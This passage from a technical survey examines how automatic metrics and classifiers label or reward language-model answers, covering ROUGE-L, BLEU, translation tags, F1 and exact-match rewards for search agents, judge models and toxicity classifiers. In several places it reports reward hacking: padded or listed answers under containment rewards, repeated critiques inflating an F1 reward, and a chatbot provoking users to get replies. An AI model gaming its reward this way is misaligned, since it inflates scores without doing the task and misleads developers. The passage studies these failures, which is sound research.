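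*The Illusion of Progress* also reports how many answers each method accepted across whole question sets. These counts avoid the selection problem, but the judge model is the only standard for them. On the 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, the judge accepted 39.0% of Mistral's answers and ROUGE-L accepted 7.8%. ROUGE-L therefore rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted, and more if it accepted any that the judge rejected. The next table gives this minimum for two models, with and without five examples of short answers in the prompt.

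| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | Mistral-7B, no examples | Mistral-7B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44% | 4% | 80% | 42% |
| SQuAD | 19% | none | 77% | 29% |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 8% | 55% | 23% |

The true shares could be higher, because each wrong acceptance offsets one wrong rejection. In the cell without a minimum, ROUGE-L accepted 22.0% of answers and the judge accepted 18.3%, so at least 17% of ROUGE-L's acceptances were wrong by the judge's standard.

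Every prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible". Mistral evidently didn't keep its answers brief enough for ROUGE-L, and five examples helped a good deal. But with the examples, Llama refused 692 questions on Natural Questions instead of 139, and the share of its answers that the judge accepted fell from 43.2% to 29.2%. A developer who looked only at ROUGE-L would have seen a small improvement, from 24.2% to 28.1%.

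Length was the most common reason acceptable answers were rejected. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. Lowering the cutoff would prevent many of these rejections but would also cause the kind of wrong acceptances that Valjakka and colleagues found.

Repeating an answer can change its label. If the reference is "Jane Austen", the answer "Jane Austen wrote it" has a ROUGE-L of 0.67. Repeating the sentence once lowers the score to 0.40. Repeating it again lowers the score to 0.29, which changes the label from good to bad although the answer makes the same claim. Most users would find the repetition annoying, so a lower score could be useful in training, but the repetitive answer gets the same label as a false one.

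Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers and measured how well a hallucination detector appeared to work when ROUGE-L labels were treated as correct. They used AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. On Natural Questions, AUROC rose from 0.852 without repetition to 0.935 with one repetition and 0.964 with four. They did not report how ROUGE-L itself changed. Repetition did not change the facts in the answers, so the detector had not become better at finding false answers. Both the detector and the labels were probably responding to length.

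BLEU did even worse as a yes-or-no label. On the answers Mistral gave without examples, averaged over the three question sets, the judge agreed with 57.3% of BLEU's bad labels. But the judge rejected about 57% of all answers, so labelling every answer bad would have been right about as often. BLEU seems to have labelled nearly every answer bad, since its bad labels covered 99.6% of the answers the judge rejected.

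Longer answers to open-ended questions are unlikely to do better. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) scored four open models on 11,515 questions from Reddit and found an average BLEU below 0.01 for every model. A cutoff of 0.1 would label most of those answers bad regardless of their quality. The study doesn't report how many of the answers people would accept, so it gives no rate of wrong rejections.

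### OK and BAD tags in machine translation

In translation, people have relabelled words that a program had already labelled. The program uses a post-edit, a machine translation that a translator has corrected, as the reference. As *MLQE-PE* (2020) describes the method, the program finds the smallest set of edits that turns the machine translation into the corrected one. It labels a word "OK" if the translator kept it and "BAD" if the translator deleted or replaced it.

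In *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023) had professional-level translators tag the same machine translations. The translators saw the source and the machine translation but not the post-edit, and marked words that distorted the meaning or broke the grammar. Two translators tagged each sentence, and if they disagreed, it went to another pair until both members of a pair agreed. The counts below cover 7,000 training sentences in each language pair.

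| | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| All words and punctuation marks | 112,342 | 120,015 |
| Tagged BAD by the program | 31,621 (28%) | 65,204 (54%) |
| Tagged BAD by translators | 10,804 (10%) | 19,952 (17%) |
| Smallest possible share of translators' OK words that the program tagged BAD | 21% | 45% |

The last row assumes that the program caught every word the translators marked. If it missed any, it must have wrongly rejected more than the row shows.

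Synonyms and changes in word order caused many of the extra BAD tags. One machine translation into Chinese meant "I am very happy to be asked to speak here". The post-edit used a word for "invited" instead of "asked" and moved "I am very happy" to the end. The program tagged the synonym and the moved words BAD, but the translators accepted them. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) notes that the edit rule has no operation for moving words, so reordering can cause every word of a translation to be counted as an error.

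The program also makes the opposite mistake. When a whole clause is wrong, translators usually mark all of it, but the program tags as OK any small words that happen to match.

Part of the gap reflects a difference in purpose. The automatic tags measure how much a translator changed, and a translator may replace a good word with a slightly better one, whereas Yang and colleagues told their translators to ignore synonyms and punctuation. The tags mislead mainly when someone uses them to decide whether a word is wrong, as developers do when they train error detectors on them.

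The gap is much wider if one BAD word is enough to reject a sentence. Of 1,000 English–German validation sentences, translators found no errors in 468, while the program found none in 78. The program's labels would therefore wrongly reject at least 83% of the sentences the translators accepted. For English–Chinese, the counts were 499 and 5, so at least 99% would be wrongly rejected.

The automatic method is still in use. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, uses it to derive word tags for 40,685 translations. The tags its rule produces have a correlation of 0.963 with older automatic tags over 633,988 words, but this only shows that the rule is consistent.

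A detector trained on such tags learns the program's standard. Yang and colleagues trained one on the automatic English–Chinese tags. On new sentences, its output correlated at 0.47 with the program's tags but only 0.22 with the translators'. Training the same kind of detector on the translators' tags raised the correlation with their tags to 0.46.

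## What F1 and exact-match rewards teach question-answering models

Error rates are measured on existing answers, but when a metric becomes the reward, training changes the answers to score higher on it. Some of these changes are predictable from simple arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from search agents, which are models that look up information before giving a short final answer. Exact match gives their answers a yes-or-no label, while F1 without a cutoff gives a continuous reward.

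### Guessing, listing and silence

Suppose a model's searches leave "Austen" and "Brontë" equally likely to be right, and the reference is one of those two words. The table shows the average reward for several outputs. "Containment" checks only whether the output contains the reference.

| Output | Strict exact match | Token F1 | F1 with a cutoff of 0.5 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two names | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
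| "Austen, Brontë" | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| "Austen or Brontë" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten names, including both | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a model is unsure which of two answers is right, strict exact match rewards it only for picking one. F1 gives a higher reward for naming both than for picking one, and with a cutoff of 0.5, naming both gets a full "good" label every time. Containment never penalises extra answers, so the best strategy is to list every plausible one.

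Listing both names can score higher under F1 even when one is more likely to be correct. If the two names have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct, the first name alone scores p₁ on average, while the list scores (p₁ + p₂) × 2/3. The list is better whenever p₂ is more than half of p₁. At 60% and 40%, the list averages 0.67 and the first name alone averages 0.6. At 80% and 20%, the first name alone is better.

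A user might well prefer "Austen or Brontë" to a confident wrong answer. But F1 scores that bare list higher than an answer that also admits doubt. "I'm not sure, but it was either Austen or Brontë" has ten words and scores only 0.18.

F1 handles uncertain details more sensibly than exact match. If the reference is "2 June 1943", the answer "June 1943" has an F1 of 0.8. Adding the right day raises the score to 1 and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.67, so a model gains on average by naming a day only if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. Under exact match, "June 1943" scores 0, so the model gains on average by guessing any day that might be right. Labeling every answer with an F1 above 0.5 as good removes F1's advantage, because all three answers then get the same label.

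No answer and a wrong answer both score zero in the table, so on average a guess scores at least as well as not answering, and these rewards don't encourage a model to say "I don't know". But training uses sampled answers, and if every attempt at a question fails, the attempts score the same as not answering, so the reward doesn't encourage guessing either. F1 should help a little here, since a poor attempt often shares a word with the reference and earns partial credit.

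If wrong answers lose points, a model can score better by not answering when it is unsure. When a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*c* and no answer scores 0, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *c* / (1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1. A developer who wants an answer every time has to deduct points for not answering too. *R1-Searcher* does this by deducting two points for output in the wrong format, which includes output without a marked final answer.

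### Answer length

Xu, Lu and colleagues compared the two rewards directly in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026). They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to rebuild Search-R1, a 2025 agent that searches a copy of Wikipedia. They trained the models with PPO, a policy-gradient method. PPO compares each reward with a second model's prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average.

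In the first 250 training steps, while training was still stable, answers had an average length of 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. Nine in ten were no longer than 4 under F1 and 3 under exact match. (The paper doesn't name the unit, which is presumably words or tokens.)

The difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but it is small, and Xu and colleagues don't report whether the extra words were alternative answers. The extra words may have remained simply because F1 penalizes them only lightly. Adding one unneeded word to a correct two-word answer lowers F1 from 1 to 0.8 but lowers exact match from 1 to 0, so an exact-match reward favors trimming much more strongly.

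*ZeroSearch* attributes the opposite problem to exact-match rewards. In preliminary experiments with this reward, the model tended to write excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. The researchers called this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without getting better at the task, and switched to F1, which penalises extra words.

Strict exact match can't reward that behaviour, because a long answer that merely includes the reference scores zero, but a containment check can. *ZeroSearch* defines exact match only for its evaluation, in the strict form, and doesn't separately define the reward it abandoned. That reward was probably a containment check called exact match, although nothing in the paper confirms this. The paper reports no measurements from the preliminary runs, and its later experiments don't compare the rewards because they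 train every agent with F1.

*R1-Searcher* supports this reading. It tested strict exact match and containment as separate rewards for a 7B model, which gave lengthy answers when trained with containment and shorter ones with strict exact match. It calls containment "cover exact match", so the two are easy to confuse. The episode in *ZeroSearch* is therefore a reason to avoid containment as a reward, but it is hardly evidence against strict exact match.

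Containment rewards recall without precision, which can go wrong outside question answering too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and write critiques of them. A judge model extracted the points in each critique and matched them with points that people had made, so recall and F1 here count points of criticism, not words. When the researchers rewarded recall, the model learned to write an excessive number of critiques. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

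Recall had looked like the best choice beforehand. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checked which score best matched their labels. With the strongest judge model, recall matched 46 and F1 matched 42. But those critiques came from models that had not trained on the score, so the test couldn't show how a model would change its answers to raise it.

Wang and colleagues turned F1 into a yes-or-no label with a cutoff of 0.5. Late in longer training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became excessively long. The reward for critiques kept rising while the reward for picking the better answer fell.

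Double counting would explain this. Suppose people made two points, and the model makes one of them along with one bad point. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and just misses the cutoff. If the model states the good point three times and the judge counts each repetition as a match, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 rises to 0.6, which passes. The paper doesn't report whether the judge counted this way. F1 may also not be the only cause, because part of the reward came from another model trained to predict the label. The researchers responded by telling the judge to check for repetition first.

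Ordinary token F1 penalises repetition, but Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets of words, in which each word counts once, so "Jane Austen" written ten times would still score 1.

### Missing answers

Length was not the main problem in the F1 runs of Xu and colleagues. Later in training the score dropped sharply, because the models had stopped giving answers. When they did answer, their accuracy stayed fairly stable. The researchers then subtracted small penalties from the F1 reward:

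reward = F1 − 0.1 if the agent never searched − 0.1 if it gave no answer

After a search, a wrong answer still earns zero, but giving no answer now earns −0.1. The table gives the average score over seven question sets.

| Training reward | 7B model, scored by exact match | 7B model, scored by F1 | 3B model, scored by exact match | 3B model, scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
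| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The 7B model scored higher after exact-match training than after plain F1 training, even when measured by F1. The 3B model scored about the same with either method. The advantage of exact-match training also varied by dataset. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the 7B model had a higher exact-match score after F1 training (0.392) than after exact-match training (0.360).

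Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a tie in the reward: giving no answer and giving a wrong answer both score zero. The success of the penalties fits that explanation, but exact match produces the same tie, and more often, because partly right answers also score zero. The tie may be necessary for the collapse, but it can't explain why F1 training collapsed and exact-match training did not.

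The paper's appendix describes a similar failure under exact match. With a different prompt, which required the model to write out its reasoning each time it received new information, the model eventually refused questions it could answer. The prompt evidently matters as well as the metric.

The table has no row for exact match with the same penalties, which might have helped it just as much. The result therefore doesn't establish that F1 is the better reward once the model is penalized for not answering. The researchers also added both penalties at once, so it's unclear how much the penalty for not searching contributed.

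*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* reports nearly the opposite result with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The researchers trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, a difficult set of questions that take two to four steps to answer. They did three runs with each reward, which were exact match, plain F1, and F1 with the 0.1 floor for well-formatted answers.

The scores below are averages over seven question collections, using each run's best version from the first 180 training steps. The last column counts attempts that ended without a usable answer and covers only the four collections of multi-step questions.

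| Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 | not given |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 22.8% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 | 12.7% |
| F1 with floor | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 | 5.0% |

The exact-match reward produced the worst results even when the models were scored by exact match, and it came last in each of the three sets of runs. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 chance, or about 4%, of coming last all three times. The chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming.

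Training with exact match may also just be slow. One run went on for 310 steps, and its score rose from 0.249 to 0.318, slightly above the 0.309 of the matching run with the floor. Plain F1 reached 0.352 in the same time.

The exact-match agents did worse mostly because they failed to finish some attempts. All three rewards worked best with two searches. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match agents were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for plain F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor. This comparison somewhat overstates the exact-match agents' accuracy if the questions they failed to finish were the harder ones.

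Many of the unfinished attempts had hit a limit of 8,192 tokens. At the start of training, about 63% of attempts hit this limit. By the end, the share had fallen to about 1% with both F1 rewards, but it was still 10%, 14% and 36% in the three exact-match runs. The researchers suggest that the limit works like a hidden penalty on length. A long attempt that never reaches an answer scores zero, so finishing sooner raises the expected reward. Under exact match, a finished but wrong answer also scores zero, which weakens the pressure to finish. The correlations in the training logs are consistent with this explanation, most clearly in the longest run, but the researchers did not test it by changing the limit.

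Their main explanation for the low score is that exact match too often gives every answer in a group the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a signal. They did not record how often this happened, but a rough calculation makes the explanation plausible. Early in training, about 4.6% of attempts were exact matches, and each group had five attempts. If all questions were equally hard, 79% of groups would contain no match. Since some questions are harder than others, the true share was probably higher. With groups of 16, the same calculation gives 47%, and the researchers acknowledge that larger groups might help more than a different reward.

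In both studies, the reward that did worse left more questions unanswered, but that reward was F1 for Xu and colleagues and exact match in the other study. The studies also used different models, training methods, prompts and training questions. Exact matches are much more common for a 7B model on fairly easy questions than for a 0.8B model on multi-step ones, which may explain why exact match worked well for Xu and colleagues. It doesn't explain why F1 made their models stop answering, since the 0.8B model also trained on plain F1, without a floor or a penalty, and kept answering.

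Model size alone doesn't explain the different results either. *R1-Searcher* also found F1 better than exact match, using a 7-billion-parameter model, though it compared only one run per reward. According to the small-agent study, the trigger for the collapse is still unknown. A developer can easily watch for it by logging the share of attempts with an answer alongside the average reward.

Rewarding a model for any attempt, by setting a floor on the reward, leads it to attempt more answers but not necessarily to get many more right. In one set of runs, the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact match rose by only 0.9 percentage points. In another set, plain F1 did better than F1 with the floor.

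The floor also makes the training reward overstate how well the model performs, so comparing reward curves can lead to picking the wrong model. In the longest runs, F1 with the floor reached the highest average reward, 0.358, compared with 0.314 for plain F1 and 0.216 for exact match. Yet its highest rate of exact matches during training was 20.5%, slightly below the 21.9% and 21.6% of the other two.

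### Searching

Both metrics score only the final answer, so a correct guess from memory gets the same reward as an answer backed by a search. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how agents search after training on exact match alone. They checked Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for three faults: not searching at all, repeating a query, and issuing a malformed or meaningless search.

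The 3B agent made at least one of these mistakes in 23.4% of its attempts. It gave an exactly matching answer in 19.8% of those attempts and in 52.0% of the others. For the 7B agent, the exact-match rates were 17.4% with such a mistake and 56.9% without one. Hard questions may explain part of this gap, since they can cause both repeated searches and wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues then got stronger evidence by changing the training. In the first stage, the agent earned a reward of 1 if any passage it retrieved contained a reference answer and 0 otherwise. In the second, it trained on exact match as before. Faulty searching by the 3B agent fell to 7.0% of attempts, and the share of attempts that retrieved a reference answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. Final accuracy was 8.0% higher than with answer-only training for the 3B model and 5.6% higher for the 7B model.

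The first-stage reward checks whether the search results contain the reference answer, so the agent can't earn it by padding its own answer, though it could presumably do so by searching more than necessary. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for faults such as repeated queries, but the check alone generally worked better. Using the search and answer rewards one after the other worked better than combining them in a single stage.

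### A judge model in place of F1

The rewards so far differ in how they treat length, unanswered questions and partial matches, but they all compare words. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a judge model that used the question and the reference to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They used GRPO to train the agent, a 7B model that searched the live web.

They tested it on 1,176 questions, using a stronger judge than the one that supplied the reward. Over three training runs, the agents that learned from the judge's labels did much better than those that learned from F1. The paper shows this difference only as learning curves. The final agent answered 71.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for the original one, but that gain also reflects a new training algorithm, better training questions and a way of recovering from errors.

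The comparison changed both the source of the reward and its form, because the judge gave a yes-or-no label and F1 gave a continuous score. It also slightly favoured the judge reward. The training judge and the test judge were both Gemini models, so an agent could have learned to score well with both by giving answers a person would not endorse. That probably had little effect, since the answers were short and the references were available. The researchers also checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement with their own.

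They also list cases in which F1 disagreed with the test judge.

| Reference | Agent's answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | no | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.67 |
| 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | no | 1.00 |
| 56000 | 56,000 | yes | 0 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | yes | 0 |
| 2 | Second | yes | 0 |

These mistakes would teach a model different things. The model can avoid the zero scores for "56,000" and "Second" by copying the references' usual style, which doesn't harm users. The wrong dates and names are more worrying because GRPO can make them more likely, as in the "Jane Eyre" example.

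Some of the errors come from the program rather than from F1 itself. The paper's definition of F1 removes punctuation, which should make "56,000" identical to "56000". The program presumably replaced the comma with a space, which splits the number into two words.

A cheap judge was good enough for this task. The training judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, cost a fifth as much as the test judge and agreed with it on 97.6% of the answers. Of the 28 disagreements, the researchers judged the cheaper model wrong in 15 and the more expensive one wrong in 13. Rewards from GPT-5-Nano, another inexpensive model, worked about equally well.

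The researchers also tried giving a small reward for wrong answers in the right format, much like the floor for the small agents, but it made almost no difference. The judge's labels, like exact match, gave zero both for no answer and for a wrong answer, and the agent still learned to answer.

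## Classifier confidence as the source of the label

A classifier can label answers that have no reference. The developer asks people to mark some answers good or bad, trains a classifier on their marks, and runs it on answers that nobody has marked. For each new answer the classifier outputs a probability *p* that a person would call it good, and a program applies a cutoff:

label = good if p ≥ τ, otherwise bad

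The developer then trains a model on these labels, just as with labels from word overlap. The developer can also skip the cutoff and use *p* as a continuous reward, or sample several answers and keep the one with the highest *p*.

A good classifier can learn to accept both "Jane Austen" and a full sentence that names her as answers to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" But without a reference answer, it has to rely on facts learned in training, and a small classifier may accept "Charlotte Brontë" because that name resembles the answers people accepted in the training data.

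### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9, people would mark 90% good. Calibration would make it easy to choose a cutoff. With costs of c_A for a wrong acceptance and c_R for a wrong rejection, accepting an answer costs (1 − p) × c_A on average and rejecting it costs p × c_R. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

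p > c_A / (c_A + c_R)

If the classifier's scores are calibrated, the cutoff is 0.5 when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, and 0.75 when wrong acceptances are three times as bad. Without calibration, the developer has to choose a cutoff by trying several on a sample that people have judged.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) defines as

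ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − confidence in bin b|

Each bin *b* holds n_b of the N predictions, all with similar confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 800 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 200 with a confidence of 0.6. If 70% of the labels in the first group and 60% in the second are correct, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier loses its calibration when the share of acceptable answers changes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 training answers are acceptable, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to 90 of those and to 10 of the unacceptable ones, so 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are acceptable. Now a weaker model answers 1,000 harder questions, and only 100 of its answers are acceptable. If the classifier gives 0.9 to the same fraction of each kind as before, that score goes to 18 of the 100 acceptable answers and 18 of the 900 unacceptable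 ones, so only 50% of the answers scored 0.9 are acceptable.

That example optimistically assumes that the new answers resemble the old ones. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which calibration got worse on unfamiliar data even where accuracy partly held up. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free checker that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

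*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models, which classify prompts and answers as safe or harmful. Even the best had an average ECE (the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and several made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence. A newer guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* did better, with an ECE of 4.3%. But *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a guard's decision was right and tested them on 13 datasets they weren't trained on. The best had an ECE of 20.6%. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but made comparatively many mistakes with confidence above 90%.

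A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)) by a constant. Dividing by 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the newer guard from 4.3% to 1.5%, but it helps yes-or-no labels less than that drop suggests, because it never changes the order of the answers. At a cutoff of 0.5 it changes no labels, and at any other cutoff it has the same effect as moving the cutoff.

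Moving the cutoff also works only if the scores vary. The same paper tested a guard that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When the guard could flag only 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

### JUICER

Users of a deployed chatbot rarely rate its replies. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 clicked thumbs up or down on about 5–6% of messages. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) used a classifier to fill in missing ratings. They tested their method, JUICER, on FITS, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers had marked every reply good or bad and explained what was wrong with the bad ones.

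A classifier with 311 million parameters learned from 20% of the marks and gave yes-or-no labels to the replies whose marks were hidden. A second model used the users' complaints to rewrite bad replies. BlenderBot 2, an older chatbot with 3 billion parameters, then trained on the good replies and the rewritten ones.

The next table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on good replies and its accuracy on bad ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

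| Input to the classifier | FITS test set | Conversations with BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and reply | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| The same, plus the user's next message | 95.8% | 59.7% |

In FITS, the next message nearly reveals the label, because users had to explain what was wrong with each bad reply. Ordinary users didn't have to do this, and the classifier had not trained on their conversations. The value of 1 − R − A, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for a coin toss. It drops from 0.92 on FITS to 0.19 on the real conversations. A developer who looked only at the FITS result would badly overestimate how accurate the labels are on real conversations.

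JUICER also used the classifier to choose the best of 60 rewrites for each bad reply. The classifier accepted at least one rewrite for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies, but this is weak evidence that the rewrites were good. If it wrongly accepted only 5% of bad rewrites, each independently, it would accept at least one in a set of 60 bad ones about 95% of the time. The rewrites had no next message from a user, so the classifier's accuracy on them was presumably closer to the 74.5% in the table.

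To evaluate the chatbots, Shi and colleagues measured token F1 against human-written corrections. They also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots, mark each reply and give a final rating out of 5. DIRECTOR is a training method that, like the CRINGE loss, learns from both good and bad replies. In "classifier as reward", a classifier learned from all the marks and scored several replies generated by BlenderBot 2, which then trained on the highest-scoring ones.

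| System | F1, test set | F1, new topics | Replies marked good | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human-written corrections only | 15.6 | 17.9 | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 16.2 | 18.5 | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 16.7 | 17.7 | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| Classifier as reward | 14.2 | 14.3 | 36.4% | 2.83 |

A higher F1 does not always come with a higher human rating. JUICER raised F1 on new topics by 3.2 points, but its final rating was slightly below the original chatbot's. The paper gives human judgements for 14 systems. Across these, F1 on the ordinary test set has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the share of replies marked good and 0.5 with the final rating. For F1 on new topics, the correlations are about 0.3 and −0.1. Many of the systems are variants of one another, so the exact values mean little, but F1 on new topics would have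 been a poor way to choose the chatbot that people rated highest.

The two human measures also conflict. Using the classifier as a reward increased the share of replies that people marked good, but the chatbot trained this way had the lowest final rating of the 14. Perhaps replies that seem fine individually can still make a dull conversation.

The classifier's labels may not have contributed much to JUICER's gains. Training on human-written corrections alone gave an F1 of 15.6 on the test set and 17.9 on new topics. Adding the replies that the classifier labelled good, but not the rewrites, gave 15.8 and 17.9. Most of the improvement in F1 came from the rewrites, which drew on users' comments about the mistakes.

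### Signals in users' later messages

When users don't rate replies, their behaviour may still show what they think of them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) turned this behaviour into yes-or-no labels in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million BlenderBot replies and as many user messages. One rule labelled a reply good if the user wrote back at all. Other rules required the user's response to be long, or required a classifier to identify it as positive or joyful.

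For each rule, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the chatbot's reply. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the program chose the one with the highest predicted probability of a good label. The results show which replies training on the labels would favour, although they did not train the chatbot itself that way.

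Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged the other properties, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| A reply is good if the user's next message | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
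| exists | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| is positive or neutral, with at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| is positive, with at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| is joyful, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Rewarding the chatbot whenever a user responded made it more controversial without making people like it more. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking users into answering. The label is the same whether the user is enjoying the conversation or angry. Rewarding joy in the user's response halved the share of controversial chatbot replies, though they point out that a chatbot trained this way might avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

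Most of the rules also made the chatbot ask for information more often, which is an easy way to get a five-word answer. The share of replies that asked for information rose from 32.5% to 60% under the rule that the next message had to be positive or neutral.

Some of these differences are small. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per rule, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% would be from 18 replies to 25. The 20-word rule left the share of unfriendly replies unchanged, which weakens the claim that length signals encourage controversy. Only the 20-word and joy rules had a statistically significant lead at the 5% level.

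*WildReward* (2026) reports better-calibrated scores from a reward model trained on real users' conversations. When the model picks the better of two answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) is below 3%. On the half of the pairs with the largest score differences, it is right about 87% of the time. These results are for comparisons, so they don't establish that any one score would work as a cutoff between good and bad answers.

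### Toxicity classifiers

Developers have used toxicity classifiers both to choose training text and to measure whether the resulting model is less toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) asked people to check the results. The classifier was Perspective API, which was trained on people's annotations of online comments and gives each text a probability of being toxic.

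The researchers scored a large collection of web pages, discarded those above a cutoff and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on the rest. This is filtering with a yes-or-no label, applied to web pages rather than to a model's own answers. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, kept only 22% of the pages. When the model continued harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 17%. Methods that used a classifier during generation reduced that chance to as little as 1%.

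People agreed that these methods made the text less toxic. But after the researchers applied strong measures, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. As in the calibration example, a change in the mix of texts would produce this effect even if the classifier stayed equally accurate. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If training reduces the number of toxic texts from 100 in 1,000 to 5, the share of its flags that are wrong rises from 10% to 71%. Further training on those flags would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text.

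These mistakes were systematic. Welbl and colleagues inspected the texts by hand and found that the wrongly flagged ones contained terms for identity groups disproportionately often. With the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Dialect had a similar effect. After filtering, the chance that the classifier gave at least one continuation a high score was 22% for prompts in African-American English and 14% for prompts in white-aligned English. But people gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

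Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text by and about some groups. It had predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups studied, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. Its predictions of African-American English, already poor, worsened more than those of white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar harm from other detoxification methods. It traces the problem to toxicity datasets in which the toxic label often coincides with African-American English or mentions of minorities.

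*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found errors mainly in the other direction. Two annotators reviewed 1,874 conversations between software developers that a pipeline built on a language model had flagged. They changed 155 labels from non-toxic to toxic and only 14 from toxic to non-toxic. The annotators could see the model's label and explanation, which may have made them less likely to disagree. The conversations were between people, so the result doesn't show how such a classifier would judge the output of a model trained on its labels.

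### Learned scorers and metrics

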